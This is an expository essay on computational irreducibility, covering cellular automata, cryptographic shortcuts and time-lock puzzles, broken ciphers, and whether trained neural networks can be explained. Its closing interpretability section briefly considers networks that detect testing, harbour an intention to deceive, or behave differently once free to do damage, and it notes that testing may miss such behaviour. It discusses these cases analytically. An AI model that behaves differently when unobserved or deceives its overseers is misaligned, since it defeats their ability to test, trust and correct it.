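For the input 1, 1 and 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the output is 0.01. We can overwrite the first two units with the values they would have had for the pair 1, 0. In the high-level account, this changes the first answer from "match" to "no match". Neither pair now counts as matching, so the final answer should be "alike", and the network's output does change to 0. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, because it replaces a value from one input with the value from another. It tests whether the network follows the steps in the high-level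 account, since a network could reach the same answers in a different way.

The main objection is that the translation τ can be chosen too freely. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one part checks whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the output, while another part computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The values of these two parts determine whether the second pair matches, so some τ also translates this circuit into the two-stage account. But to imitate a change in the first answer, we would have to rewrite the function of the other part. It would be odd to say that this circuit really works in two stages. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an older version of this worry, that if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

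Researchers often allow only linear translations, such as rotations. One team trained a network on a version of the pairs task and could not match the two-stage account to any groups of neurons until they rotated the space of the neurons' values. But some small networks store information in non-linear ways, so researchers who allow only linear translations could miss a correct explanation.

High-level accounts of trained networks also rarely fit perfectly. If a network gives the wrong answer for one input, an account that lists this exception will fit better than the simple two-stage one. We may still prefer the simple account, partly because it lets us call the exception a mistake.

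An account can also pass the test without being useful. Every system is a perfect abstraction of itself, so the full list of cell updates passes. We can use causal abstraction to check whether an account is accurate, but we must separately judge whether it is short enough for a person to follow.

### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) uses simple equations for averages over the whole grid to predict large-scale outcomes in the Game of Life. The equations work only after being fitted to simulation data, and a model built from the cell rule predicts the outcomes much less well. The fitted equations therefore give good predictions without explaining why the rule leads to those outcomes. The title's claim of strong emergence goes too far, though, because running the rule still produces the outcomes, and the failure of one model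 built from the rule doesn't show that they have some other source.

We can also explain events that we could not have predicted. Bedau ran the Game of Life from two random starting patterns. A glider was emerging from one by step 26, while the other had produced none by step 115. He argues that in general we can't tell whether a pattern will produce a glider without running it. If a glider from such a pattern later crosses empty space and turns on a distant cell, its arrival explains why the cell turned on, and we can say what would have prevented it.

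## What does cryptography show about shortcuts that exist but stay hidden?

Nobody knows whether Rule 30 has a shortcut. Cryptographers build systems that do have one, and try to ensure that only people who know a secret can use it. We can use these systems to compare what those people can compute with what everyone else can.

### One-way functions and keys

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly. No known method would let today's computers recover the primes from the product within a lifetime. Cryptographers call a function *one-way* if, like this multiplication, it is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

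More exactly, a function f is one-way if a polynomial-time program can compute it, but no such program can reliably find an input that leads to a given output. Let x be a random string of n bits and let A be any polynomial-time program, which may itself flip coins. Its chance of success,

$$\Pr\left[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\right],$$

must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this kind as n grows. A does not have to find x itself, since any input with the same output counts.

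A *key* is a short string of secret random bits that controls how a cipher scrambles a message. A *pseudorandom generator* is a rule that stretches a key into a much longer string, which no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The test may use the generator's rule but not the key, and it may be one that nobody has thought of yet. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) lists pseudorandom generators, digital signatures and secure secret-key encryption among the things that exist if and only if one-way functions do.

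### A million bits from a 128-bit key

AES, a standard cipher for internet connections, can serve as a pseudorandom generator. A program uses a 128-bit key to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and joins the results. Each result has 128 bits, so 7,813 of them are enough for a million bits. The program and key together take up fewer than 20,000 bits, so they are a short description of the million. The million bits are also not logically deep, because the program produces them in a few milliseconds.

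Nobody knows a practical way to recover that description from the output alone. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years to try them all, and the best published attacks on AES are only slightly faster.

An observer with unlimited time could tell the output from coin flips by trying every key. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length, so the chance that a million coin flips match any of its outputs is at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹'⁸⁷². A string that matches therefore almost certainly came from the generator.

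The same limit applies to data compression. Suppose a fast program could compress every string to nearly its shortest description. It would reduce the generator's output to about 20,000 bits or fewer, but would leave almost every string of coin flips at nearly a million bits. The program could therefore distinguish the two efficiently, which is impossible if pseudorandom generators exist. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient way of producing strings makes almost-optimal compression hard on average.

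Liu and Pass found a similar connection for uniformly random strings. Let Kᵗ(s) be the length of the shortest program that prints s within a time limit t, which is a fixed polynomial in the length of s. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ can be computed by running every short enough program until its time is up, but there are exponentially many programs to try. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if there is a fixed polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) points out that this result concerns descriptions with a time limit, and that certifying a string as truly random is a different problem.

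### A time-lock puzzle

Suppose someone wants to encrypt a diary so that nobody can read it for fifty years. They could use a key that one computer would take fifty years to find, but a thousand computers searching together would find it a thousand times as fast. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a computation that extra computers would not speed up.

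They chose repeated squaring. The rule is x → x² mod N, which means squaring the number and keeping the remainder after dividing by N. Here N is the product of two large secret primes, p and q. After T steps the state is

$$x^{2^T} \bmod N.$$

If N = 77, x = 2 and T = 10, the ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the answer faster. Let φ = (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 6 × 10 = 60. Euler's theorem implies that 2⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 77, so we can subtract any multiple of 60 from the exponent without changing the answer. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1024, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

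The same method works for a million steps. Dividing 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ by 60 leaves a remainder of 16, and dividing 2¹⁶ by 77 leaves a remainder of 9, which is the millionth state.

With such a small N, anyone can also see that the states repeat every four steps. Large random primes make a short cycle extremely unlikely, and a designer can choose primes that rule it out.

The creator of a puzzle uses the shortcut to find the final state, combines that state with the key to the message, publishes the result with N, x and T, and destroys p and q. A solver who could work out φ would have the shortcut too, but finding φ is as hard as factoring N, because anyone who knows N and φ can calculate p and q. For example, if N = 77 and φ = 60, then p + q = N − φ + 1 = 18, and the only two numbers with sum 18 and product 77 are 7 and 11.

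However, nobody has proved that a solver needs φ to get the answer faster. Rivest and colleagues say only that there "seems to be no faster way" than doing T squarings in sequence, and that they see no obvious way to share the work among many computers.

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator also uses repeated squaring, and outputs the last binary digit of each state as a pseudorandom bit. If factoring is hard and the primes are suitable, no efficient test can distinguish these digits from coin flips. Yet a person with the factors can compute the billionth digit without computing the ones before it, so a sequence can have a very good shortcut and still look random to people who don't know the factors.

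### LCS35

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule for its 35th anniversary. The capsule was to stay shut until someone solved LCS35, a time-lock puzzle that Rivest had designed to last another 35 years. In this puzzle, N had about 2,048 binary digits, x was 2 and T was about 80 trillion.

In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explains how he chose T. He estimated that a computer in 1999 could do 3,000 squarings per second. At that speed, the puzzle would take more than 800 years. He then assumed that computers would become 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster a year after that, making them about 65 times faster by 2034.

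Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. He used an ordinary Intel Core i7 processor and needed three and a half years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019) gives the computing time as three years and three months. That is about 780,000 squarings per second, or 260 times the 1999 estimate.

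A second team solved the puzzle on 10 May 2019 after only two months of computation, using a programmable chip and a new squaring algorithm. The hidden message was "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!"

Neither solver found the shortcut, so both carried out all 80 trillion squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that this basic challenge "remains unbroken". He had misjudged how long each squaring would take. With the factors, a computer would have needed only about 2,100 squarings. About 47 would reduce the exponent 2ᵀ, because T has 47 binary digits, and the rest would raise 2 to the reduced exponent.

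Rivest has since set a harder puzzle. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that it has a 3,072-bit N and requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, it is expected to last until at least 2034, the original target date for LCS35.

### Breaking Rule 30

In *Cryptography with Cellular Automata*, Wolfram (1986) proposed using Rule 30 as a cipher. The cells form a ring, and their starting values are the key. The successive values of one cell form a *keystream*, which the sender combines with the message by XOR. The receiver uses the same key to produce the same keystream, then applies XOR again to recover the message.

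Wolfram found no statistical regularities in half a million bits generated from a single starting 1. He knew of no systematic way to find the key that took less than exponential time in the number of cells. He suggested a ring of 127 cells, which allows about 1.7 × 10³⁸ keys.

Meier and Staffelbach broke this version in their 1991 paper *Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata*. They assumed the attacker knows part of the message, such as a standard greeting. Applying XOR to that part and its encrypted form reveals the matching keystream, which is part of one column of the Rule 30 pattern.

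If the attacker also knew the column on its right, they could work out the rest of the ring with the formula from Jen's proof, left = new XOR (centre OR right). Wolfram knew this by 1985 from Richard and Carl Feynman, but he thought the missing column would be too hard to find.

Meier and Staffelbach guessed the cells to the right of the known column at random and ran the rule forwards to get a candidate for the missing column. A wrong guess often produces the correct column because changes in Rule 30 spread left at only about a quarter of a cell per step, so most of the guessed cells do not affect the missing column in the time available.

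Their smallest example has five cells. The known column, in brackets below, is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If the attacker guesses that the cell to its right starts as 1, Rule 30 gives the right-hand column 1, 1, 1, 0 whatever the other cells are. The formula then fills in the left side:

```
step 0   1 0 1 1 [0] 1
step 1     0 1 0 [0] 1
step 2       1 1 [1] 1
step 3         0 [0] 0
step 4           [0]
```

The first four digits of the top row are the other cells of the ring, so the attacker has the whole key after guessing one bit.

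A ring of 17 cells has 131,072 possible keys but, on average, only about 42 possible right-hand columns. Meier and Staffelbach then attacked 100 random keys for each of several larger ring sizes and averaged the number of guesses over the easier half. The average was about 1,700 guesses for 120 or 130 cells and about 23,000 for 200 cells. They estimated that a secure ring would need about 1,000 cells.

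The attack can also distinguish the keystream from coin flips. Given a long enough stretch of bits, the attacker looks for a key that produces the first part and checks whether it also produces the rest. For a ring of 127 cells, this often succeeds within seconds on a modern computer, so the keystream was not pseudorandom even though it passed Wolfram's statistical tests. Such tests check for particular kinds of pattern, such as an excess of 1s or blocks that occur too often, so passing them doesn't rule out other kinds.

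The attack doesn't provide a faster way to predict Rule 30 than running it. The attacker has to run the rule step by step for each guess and, after finding the key, still has to run the ring to get the rest of the keystream. So a computationally irreducible system could make a poor cipher. The attack also doesn't answer Wolfram's prize questions, which concern an infinite row with a known start and no secret to find.

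### Why chaotic ciphers failed

Since the late 1980s, designers have proposed many ciphers based on chaotic maps, which seem suited to encryption because a tiny change in the starting value eventually leads to completely different values. *Cryptanalysis of two chaotic encryption schemes* reports that attackers broke most of these ciphers, and attributes this to a lack of strict scrutiny.

The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) has a shortcut that lets an attacker narrow down a key from its keystream. Suppose the key is the starting value x₀, and each keystream bit is 0 when the state is below 1/2 and 1 when it is above. If the key is 0.3, the first seven bits are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The attacker can replace each bit with the XOR of all the bits up to and including it, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. These are the first binary digits of u = (2/π) arcsin √x₀, and they already place the key between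 0.297 and 0.309.

The bits that make the trajectory hard to compress also reveal the key. Each further bit halves the range for u, so about 50 bits reveal almost all of a double-precision key without a search.

In a good cipher, changing one bit of the key changes about half of the output from the start. In the logistic map, nearly equal keys give nearly equal states at first, so an attacker can tell when a guess is close and gradually improve it. Rounding adds another weakness because it can trap trajectories in cycles.

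More elaborate designs often leak information in other ways. One scheme examined in *Cryptanalysis of two chaotic encryption schemes* used bits from the logistic map to control how it shifted and combined blocks of the message. An attacker who could choose messages to be encrypted could learn about the map's trajectory from the ciphertexts.

Teşeleanu's *Security Analysis of a Color Image Encryption Scheme* examines a 2022 cipher that uses a chaotic system to generate a secret rearrangement. Its designers claimed 498 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2⁴⁹⁸ steps. But under one key, all images with the same size and the same sum of pixel values get the same rearrangement. An attacker can therefore try to recover the rearrangement directly and ignore the chaotic system that generated it.

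*Some hints for the design of digital chaos-based cryptosystems* (2008) cites at least ten papers that break particular schemes, and concludes that designers need a good grounding in the theory of dynamical systems. *A Basic Framework for the Cryptanalysis of Digital Chaos-Based Cryptography* (2008) collects methods from that theory for finding flaws in such schemes. *Depreciating Motivation and Empirical Security Analysis of Chaos-Based Image and Video Encryption* (Preishuber, Hütter and colleagues, 2018) questions both the case for using chaos and the experiments that designers offer as evidence of security. Web browsers routinely receive images encrypted with ordinary ciphers, although many designers say these ciphers are unsuitable for images.

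### Security without proof

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by showing that P ≠ NP, which means that a computer can't solve some problems in polynomial time even though it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P = NP, no function is one-way, because a computer that can efficiently check whether an input gives the right output could also efficiently find such an input.

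A cipher must be hard to break for almost every key. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee this, because it would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case. Wolfram had suggested that finding a Rule 30 key was equivalent to solving general Boolean equations, which is NP-hard, but Meier and Staffelbach found typical keys quickly.

Confidence in AES and in the difficulty of factoring comes from decades of failed attacks. The difficulty of factoring also depends on the attacker's equipment, because a large enough quantum computer could factor N efficiently using Shor's algorithm. For numbers the size of LCS35's N, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduces the estimated size of that computer from 20 million qubits, its basic units, to one million.

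Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, describe a design with half that number. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions a proposal for fewer than 100,000 qubits, though the connections between them would be harder to build and the computation would take nearly a month. Such machines do not yet exist, but one of them could solve LCS35, unchanged since 1999, without the 80 trillion squarings.

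Suppose Rivest had published only N and the squaring rule, without mentioning that he had made N from two primes. Other people would have seen a one-line rule with a known starting state, a sequence that looked random and no apparent way to reach a distant step except by computing all the earlier ones. We have much the same evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible. Nobody hid a shortcut in Rule 30, which makes one less likely. But a system can have a shortcut that observers can't find, so forty years of failing to find one for Rule 30 don't prove that it has none.

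## Is a trained neural network computationally irreducible?

Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, produces the program that a trained neural network runs, and the result often looks tangled. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram argues that this is because training finds complicated computations that happen to give the right answers, and that most of these computations are irreducible. If he is right, we shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of how a trained network works.

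His evidence comes from systems far simpler than neural networks, which he chose because he could draw everything that happens inside them.

### Patterns that live for 50 steps

A *rule array* works like a cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step can follow either of two rules. In Wolfram's main example, these are Rule 4 and Rule 146. Rule 4 leaves a 1 in place if both its neighbours are 0, and sets all other cells to 0. Rule 146 replaces a lone 1 with two 1s, one on each side of it. The choices of rule across the array correspond to a network's weights.

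Wolfram wanted an array in which a single 1 starts a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. His program switched the rule at one random place, ran the array again and kept the change unless it moved the pattern's lifetime further from 50. Repeating this eventually produced such an array. Different random choices led to different arrays. A few were simple, but in most of them a complicated pattern happened to die out after 50 steps.

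Yet a very simple solution exists. Suppose every place uses Rule 4, so the lone 1 stays in place at every step. At the step where the pattern should end, we switch that one cell to Rule 146. A 1 between two 0s becomes 0 under Rule 146, and its neighbours stay 0 under Rule 4, so the row is empty from then on. Wolfram notes that this single change is enough, but that random mutation normally fails to find it.

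Wolfram also trained an array to compute a function f(x) that jumps between 0 and 1. The position of a single 1 in the first row represents x, and the position of the 1 in the last row represents f(x). This time the program kept any mutation that didn't increase the total error on a set of examples. After 50,000 mutations the array came close to computing the function, and again he could not identify a mechanism.

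He thinks irreducibility also explains why such a crude method works. In his view, complicated behaviour is so varied that some change nearly always brings an improvement, so the search rarely gets stuck. He compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, which fit together but have no deeper reason for their pattern.

Wolfram holds that even an irreducible system always contains *pockets of reducibility*, aspects of its behaviour that we can predict with little work, like the pressure of a gas. He expects large networks to have some, but he says it isn't clear that we will learn anything from them about how the networks process information.

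### Does a complicated pattern mean an irreducible one?

Wolfram expects the processes in his arrays to be irreducible but doesn't prove it. He judges by eye that the patterns are complicated, which can be misleading. Rule 146 usually looks random, yet it has an exact coarse summary. The logistic map also looks random, yet it has a formula. Someone would have to search for a summary of an array before concluding that it has none.

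It is also unclear what irreducibility means for a single array. For Rule 30, the question is how the work of finding row n grows with n, but a trained array has a fixed number of rows. We also have a shortcut for the task it learned, because f(x) gives the right output for nearly all the training inputs without running the array. We still can't explain why this arrangement of rules computes f, but that is a separate problem from predicting the output.

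Wolfram's case is stronger for unfamiliar inputs. He also started the trained array from rows with several 1s. Some of these still led to an output of 0 or 1, but he found no simple description of which rows led to which outcome, and changing a few cells could change the outcome unpredictably.

The search method also affects the result, and it explains at least part of why the solutions look accidental. In another experiment, the array's two rules were AND and XOR, and the pattern had to last 30 steps. Random mutation needed 1,705 attempts, of which 780 contributed to the final array, and the solutions again looked accidental. Wolfram then had the program test every possible change and make the best one. Starting from a uniform array, the program found what he calls a "mechanical" solution.

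Gradient descent also moves in the direction of fastest improvement, so in this respect it is closer to the method that found the tidy solution. But when Wolfram used that method to learn f(x), it got stuck from almost any starting array, so we can't conclude that gradient descent tends to produce tidy networks either.

Wolfram also concludes that insisting on understandable solutions would deprive machine learning of much of its power. One of his examples is an array that computes a single update of Rule 30. An engineer can write the rule using only AND and XOR operations, laid out one after another. The resulting array is easy to follow but considerably larger than those that mutation finds. This example supports a more modest conclusion than Wolfram's, that an understandable array can need more cells to compute exactly the same function.

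### Would training settle on the cheapest computation?

Researchers at the company Pathway also expect trained systems to be irreducible, but for nearly the opposite reason. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new design for language models, and an appendix lists properties the researchers expect of any efficient system for language and reasoning. They assume that a learning system will probably settle on the computation that solves its problem with the least effort. To find the currents in a network of resistors, for example, they would expect the system to solve the equations that follow from Ohm's law rather than simulate individual electrons.

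On this view, a trained system already computes its results in the easiest way possible, so nobody could predict or even approximate them with less work than running the system.

Kosowski and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and there is evidence against it. Wolfram's mutations normally missed a solution that needed only one well-placed rule. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) reports something similar for language models trained to predict the next row of an elementary cellular automaton. A model only needs to apply the rule to the current row, but the paper found that models could learn more complex solutions that also used earlier rows, probably because they had far more weights than the task required.

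It isn't obvious why training would favour efficient computation. A forward pass through a standard network takes the same number of multiplications whatever the weights are, so gradient descent doesn't directly favour weights that need less computation. A small network may have to use its layers efficiently to learn a hard task, but this is a weaker pressure than a direct reward for efficiency would be. Engineers also routinely train small networks to imitate large ones and often keep most of the accuracy, which would be impossible if the large networks had no approximation that took less computation.

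Even if a trained neural network is computationally irreducible, that wouldn't mean we can't explain it. The school method for adding two long numbers is to work through the digits one by one, carrying where necessary. No method can do the job with much less work, because every method has to read all the digits. But we can explain in a few sentences how and why the school method works.

Kosowski and colleagues seem to accept this, since they present their own model as both irreducible and easy to interpret. They report that certain connections in it grow stronger whenever the text concerns a given concept. This is a company's account of its own fairly small model, but the two properties are compatible.

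### A single forward pass is short

The case for calling a neural network computationally irreducible depends on which process is meant, and most arguments leave this unclear. A network carries out one forward pass to process an input, a chatbot runs many forward passes in sequence to write an answer, and training produces the weights.

Chatbots use a network called a *transformer*, which reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, pieces about the length of a word or part of one. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, and the number of layers is fixed however long the text is. A forward pass can therefore do a huge number of calculations side by side, but only a limited number one after another.

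Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) turned this into a theorem by comparing transformers with logic circuits. A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed *depth* (the longest path from input to output) and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. A simple program must also be able to construct the circuit for each input length.

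*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) states the current version of the result. A circuit of this kind can simulate a transformer's forward pass on an input of length n if the transformer stores each number with at most a constant multiple of log n bits.

This applies to Rule 110, since predicting one of its cells is P-complete. If one transformer could predict any cell in a single forward pass, for rows of every length, then constant-depth circuits could solve every polynomial-time problem, which most computer scientists think is impossible. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues more broadly that models whose work can all run in parallel are bound to fail on problems that need many steps in sequence, and gives cellular automata as one example.

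To compute row 1,000 of Rule 30 in one forward pass, a network with 100 layers must advance ten rows per layer. If each layer used a lookup table, as in Natal and Al-saadi's method, the table would need 2²¹ entries, or about two million. For row 10,000, each layer would have to advance 100 rows, and the table would need 2²⁰¹ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A layer could do much better only if Rule 30 has a shortcut that we don't know about.

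The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes an attempt at this kind of task using a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 weights, trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton with rows 64 cells wide. Given the upper part of a pattern, the network had to predict how it continued. Its predictions were usually right where the behaviour was simple, but often only roughly right, with errors in the detail, where it was complicated. More training helped less and less, although the error still dropped suddenly now and then. We would expect these results from a limit on depth, but the experiment can't distinguish that limit from a simple failure to learn.

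The theorem also covers only what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real network has a maximum input length, and a big enough network could store all the answers for inputs up to any fixed length. So we can't use the theorem to work out how many rows of Rule 30 a particular chatbot can compute.

A forward pass is hard to understand mainly because it involves billions of weights, few of which mean anything to a reader. Irreducibility is a lesser obstacle because the pass is too short to contain a long irreducible process. Anyone with the weights can predict its output by running it, often in a fraction of a second.

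A short computation can still be hard to analyse. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Similarly, it could be very hard to find out whether any input makes a network produce some dangerous output, even though checking one input takes a single forward pass.

### Writing an answer takes many passes

A chatbot writes one token per forward pass and adds it to the text it reads on the next pass. This removes the limit on depth, because each pass can continue from what the earlier ones wrote. A model that can't compute row 1,000 of Rule 30 directly could write out each row in turn, which would take a million digits. Many chatbots can also write a short program and have an ordinary computer run it, which is much quicker.

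Kosowski and colleagues note that transformers that work in this way are universal if they have unlimited time and space to write. The general limits on predicting computers then apply to them, so no algorithm can decide, for every possible prompt, whether such an idealised model will ever write a particular word. Real chatbots have a maximum length, so we can always find out by running them until they stop, but no general method reliably gets the answer much sooner.

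The strongest case for irreducibility in neural networks relies on the difficulty of the problem the network is given. If someone asks a chatbot for the centre cell in row one million of Rule 30 and it answers correctly, we can't predict its answer without solving the problem ourselves. That difficulty comes from Rule 30, so we would face it equally with a pocket calculator programmed to run the rule.

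As with Rule 110 and the Game of Life, these limits concern the worst case, and many answers are easy to predict. We know without running a competent chatbot that it will say the capital of France is Paris. Even in the Rule 30 case, we might confidently predict that the chatbot will write a correct program, though we don't know whether the program will print 0 or 1.

Some of the unpredictability of chatbots comes from missing information rather than limited computing time, so it resembles the doubling map more than Rule 30. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Someone who has the weights but not the random numbers can't predict the exact text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) also mentions tiny rounding differences that depend on the hardware. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference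 could change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then change too.

### Training is sensitive to tiny changes

During training, the state is the complete list of weights. At each step, gradient descent changes every weight w_i according to

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\left(w^{(n)}\right),$$

where L is the *loss*, a measure of the network's error on training examples, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step.

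Sometimes this process has a shortcut. Suppose a network has only one weight and its loss is (w − 3)². With ε = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 0.8, so after n steps

$$w^{(n)} = 3 + 0.8^n\left(w^{(0)} - 3\right).$$

The formula gives the weight at step 1,000 directly. If the loss is (w₁w₂ − 3)² instead, the slope for each weight depends on the other. In a large network, each weight's next change can depend on all the other weights.

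In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) call this feedback and treat it as one reason training is hard to understand. Engineers know the rule, the starting weights and the data, which is far more than a meteorologist knows about the atmosphere. But they often can't predict even roughly how a change to the set-up will affect training, so they proceed by trial and error.

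Another reason is that training is sensitive to the starting weights. Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random values.

Stein and Raidl instead cite experiments that changed the range or spread of the random numbers used as starting weights. In one case this raised or lowered the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points, and in another it determined whether training worked at all. They argue that the change is small because it alters only one or two settings. I don't find the parallel with chaos convincing, because those settings affect every weight in the network at once. The experiments show that a bad start can ruin training, which is a more ordinary kind of sensitivity.

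The two findings are compatible. Networks that start from different random weights of a suitable size usually end up making about the same number of mistakes, but not exactly the same mistakes. A tiny change can therefore lead to a very different network that performs almost equally well.

Training can be described coarsely. Wolfram remarks that the loss of a large network tends to follow a smooth curve, and he takes this as a sign of reducibility, though he gives no measurements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes developmental interpretability, a field in which researchers look for distinct stages and sudden transitions in training. One of the field's measures estimates a network's effective complexity, which can differ between two networks with the same loss. But we can't tell what a network has learned from a smooth loss curve alone, because the loss is an average over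 many examples, and improvement on one kind of question can hide a decline on another.

Sensitivity doesn't show that training is irreducible. The starting weights are stored in a computer, so engineers can know them exactly, and if they repeat every operation in the same order, they will get the same network. We know of no general way to find the final weights without running the training steps, but as with Rule 30, that doesn't prove there is none.

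Even if training is irreducible, the network it produces might not be. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking them takes only one multiplication. Training could likewise be a long and unpredictable search with a simple result, but we can only find out by studying the trained network.

### Does irreducibility make interpretability hopeless?

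Some people who work on AI safety use irreducibility to argue against relying on *interpretability*, research that tries to explain a network's outputs by what happens inside it. They argue that the behaviour of a powerful future system that acts in the world will depend on its surroundings as well as its weights, and they expect the combination to be irreducible, as ecosystems and brains appear to be. The only dependable way to find out what the system does in a situation would then be to run it there. They accept that simple, coarse models could make some reliable predictions, but think a detailed study of the network's internals would take too long to be useful.

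The Human Brain Project, a large European research programme that began in 2013, fell far short of its aim of simulating a human brain. It is often cited in discussions of neural networks, but the comparison is not very close, because neuroscientists can't record every connection in a living brain or run the same brain twice from exactly the same state. Researchers can do both with a neural network, and can change any number inside it to see what happens.

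A more fundamental reply is that an explanation can be useful without predicting everything. I can't predict the moves of a chess program that is much better than me, because if I could, I would play as well as it does. But I can predict that it will beat me. Similarly, researchers might find that one part of a network registers whether the network is being tested, and that overwriting that part's value makes the network behave much worse. They would have learned something important about the network, even though they still couldn't predict its next sentence.

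The argument would also apply to people. Nobody can compute what a friend will say next from the state of the friend's brain, and if brains are irreducible, nobody ever will. But we make many good predictions about our friends from what we know of their aims and habits. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut that predicts every detail, but many particular questions may still take little computation to answer, and we have to examine those one at a time.

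These predictions might still fail when they matter most. An explanation that holds in every situation researchers have examined could fail in a new one, and an intention to deceive might depend on details that a coarse account misses. This worry is serious, but it is mainly about not knowing what situations the system will meet. We would have the same problem with a network whose every output was easy to compute, so irreducibility adds little to it.

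The worry applies at least as much to the alternative of running the system and watching it. A test shows only what the system does in situations its testers thought of. If the fear is that the system will behave differently once it is free to do real damage, running it in those conditions would reveal the problem too late to prevent the damage.

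## How short can an accurate explanation of a network be, and how hard is it to find?

Nobody can read a network's billions of weights, so a much shorter explanation that gives the same answers would be useful. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) studies when such an explanation is impossible, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

Rao treats a network as a function f that gives an output for every input. An explanation is a second function g that imitates f and is simple enough for a person to understand. He measures simplicity by program length, although a short program can be hard to follow, as Rule 30 shows. His *complexity gap theorem* is that

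$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x,$$

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language.

To prove this, suppose g matched f on every input. Then they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. But K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and this program is shorter, which is a contradiction.

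This is little more than the definition of "shortest", and it applies to a thermostat as much as to a chatbot. It doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether those errors matter. Rao also proves that the worst error must be at least the smallest possible gap between two different outputs. For a network that answers yes or no, that means at least one wrong answer. If the output can be any real number, two different outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the theorem sets no minimum size for the error.

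### A million bits or one line

A yes-or-no function of 20 binary digits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so we can write it as a table with one bit for each input. By the counting argument for strings, fewer than one such function in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than its table. If we choose the answers by flipping coins, the function almost certainly has no description much shorter than its table.

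The *parity* function returns 1 if the input contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Its table is just as long, but the whole function can be written in Python as `bin(x).count("1")%2`, which is 19 characters, or 152 bits.

Short explanations of a random function are almost useless. Any one explanation agrees with the function on about half of the inputs, and a much better match is extremely unlikely. The chance that any program of up to 280 bits is right on at least 51% of the inputs is less than one in a million.

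Rao proves that, for a random function, any explanation up to about 18% of the table's length (189,000 bits in our example) is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. He states the theorem for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but an explanation that stores 60% of the table and answers "no" to everything else would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs.

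A very complicated function can also have a good short explanation. Suppose a function of 60 binary digits computes parity, except that it gives the opposite answer on a million inputs picked at random. An exact description takes about 41 million bits, nearly all of them for the list of exceptions. Yet the explanation "it computes parity" is wrong on fewer than one input in a trillion. That explanation is excellent if the exceptions are harmless, but it leaves out the most important fact if they are the inputs on which a network does something dangerous.

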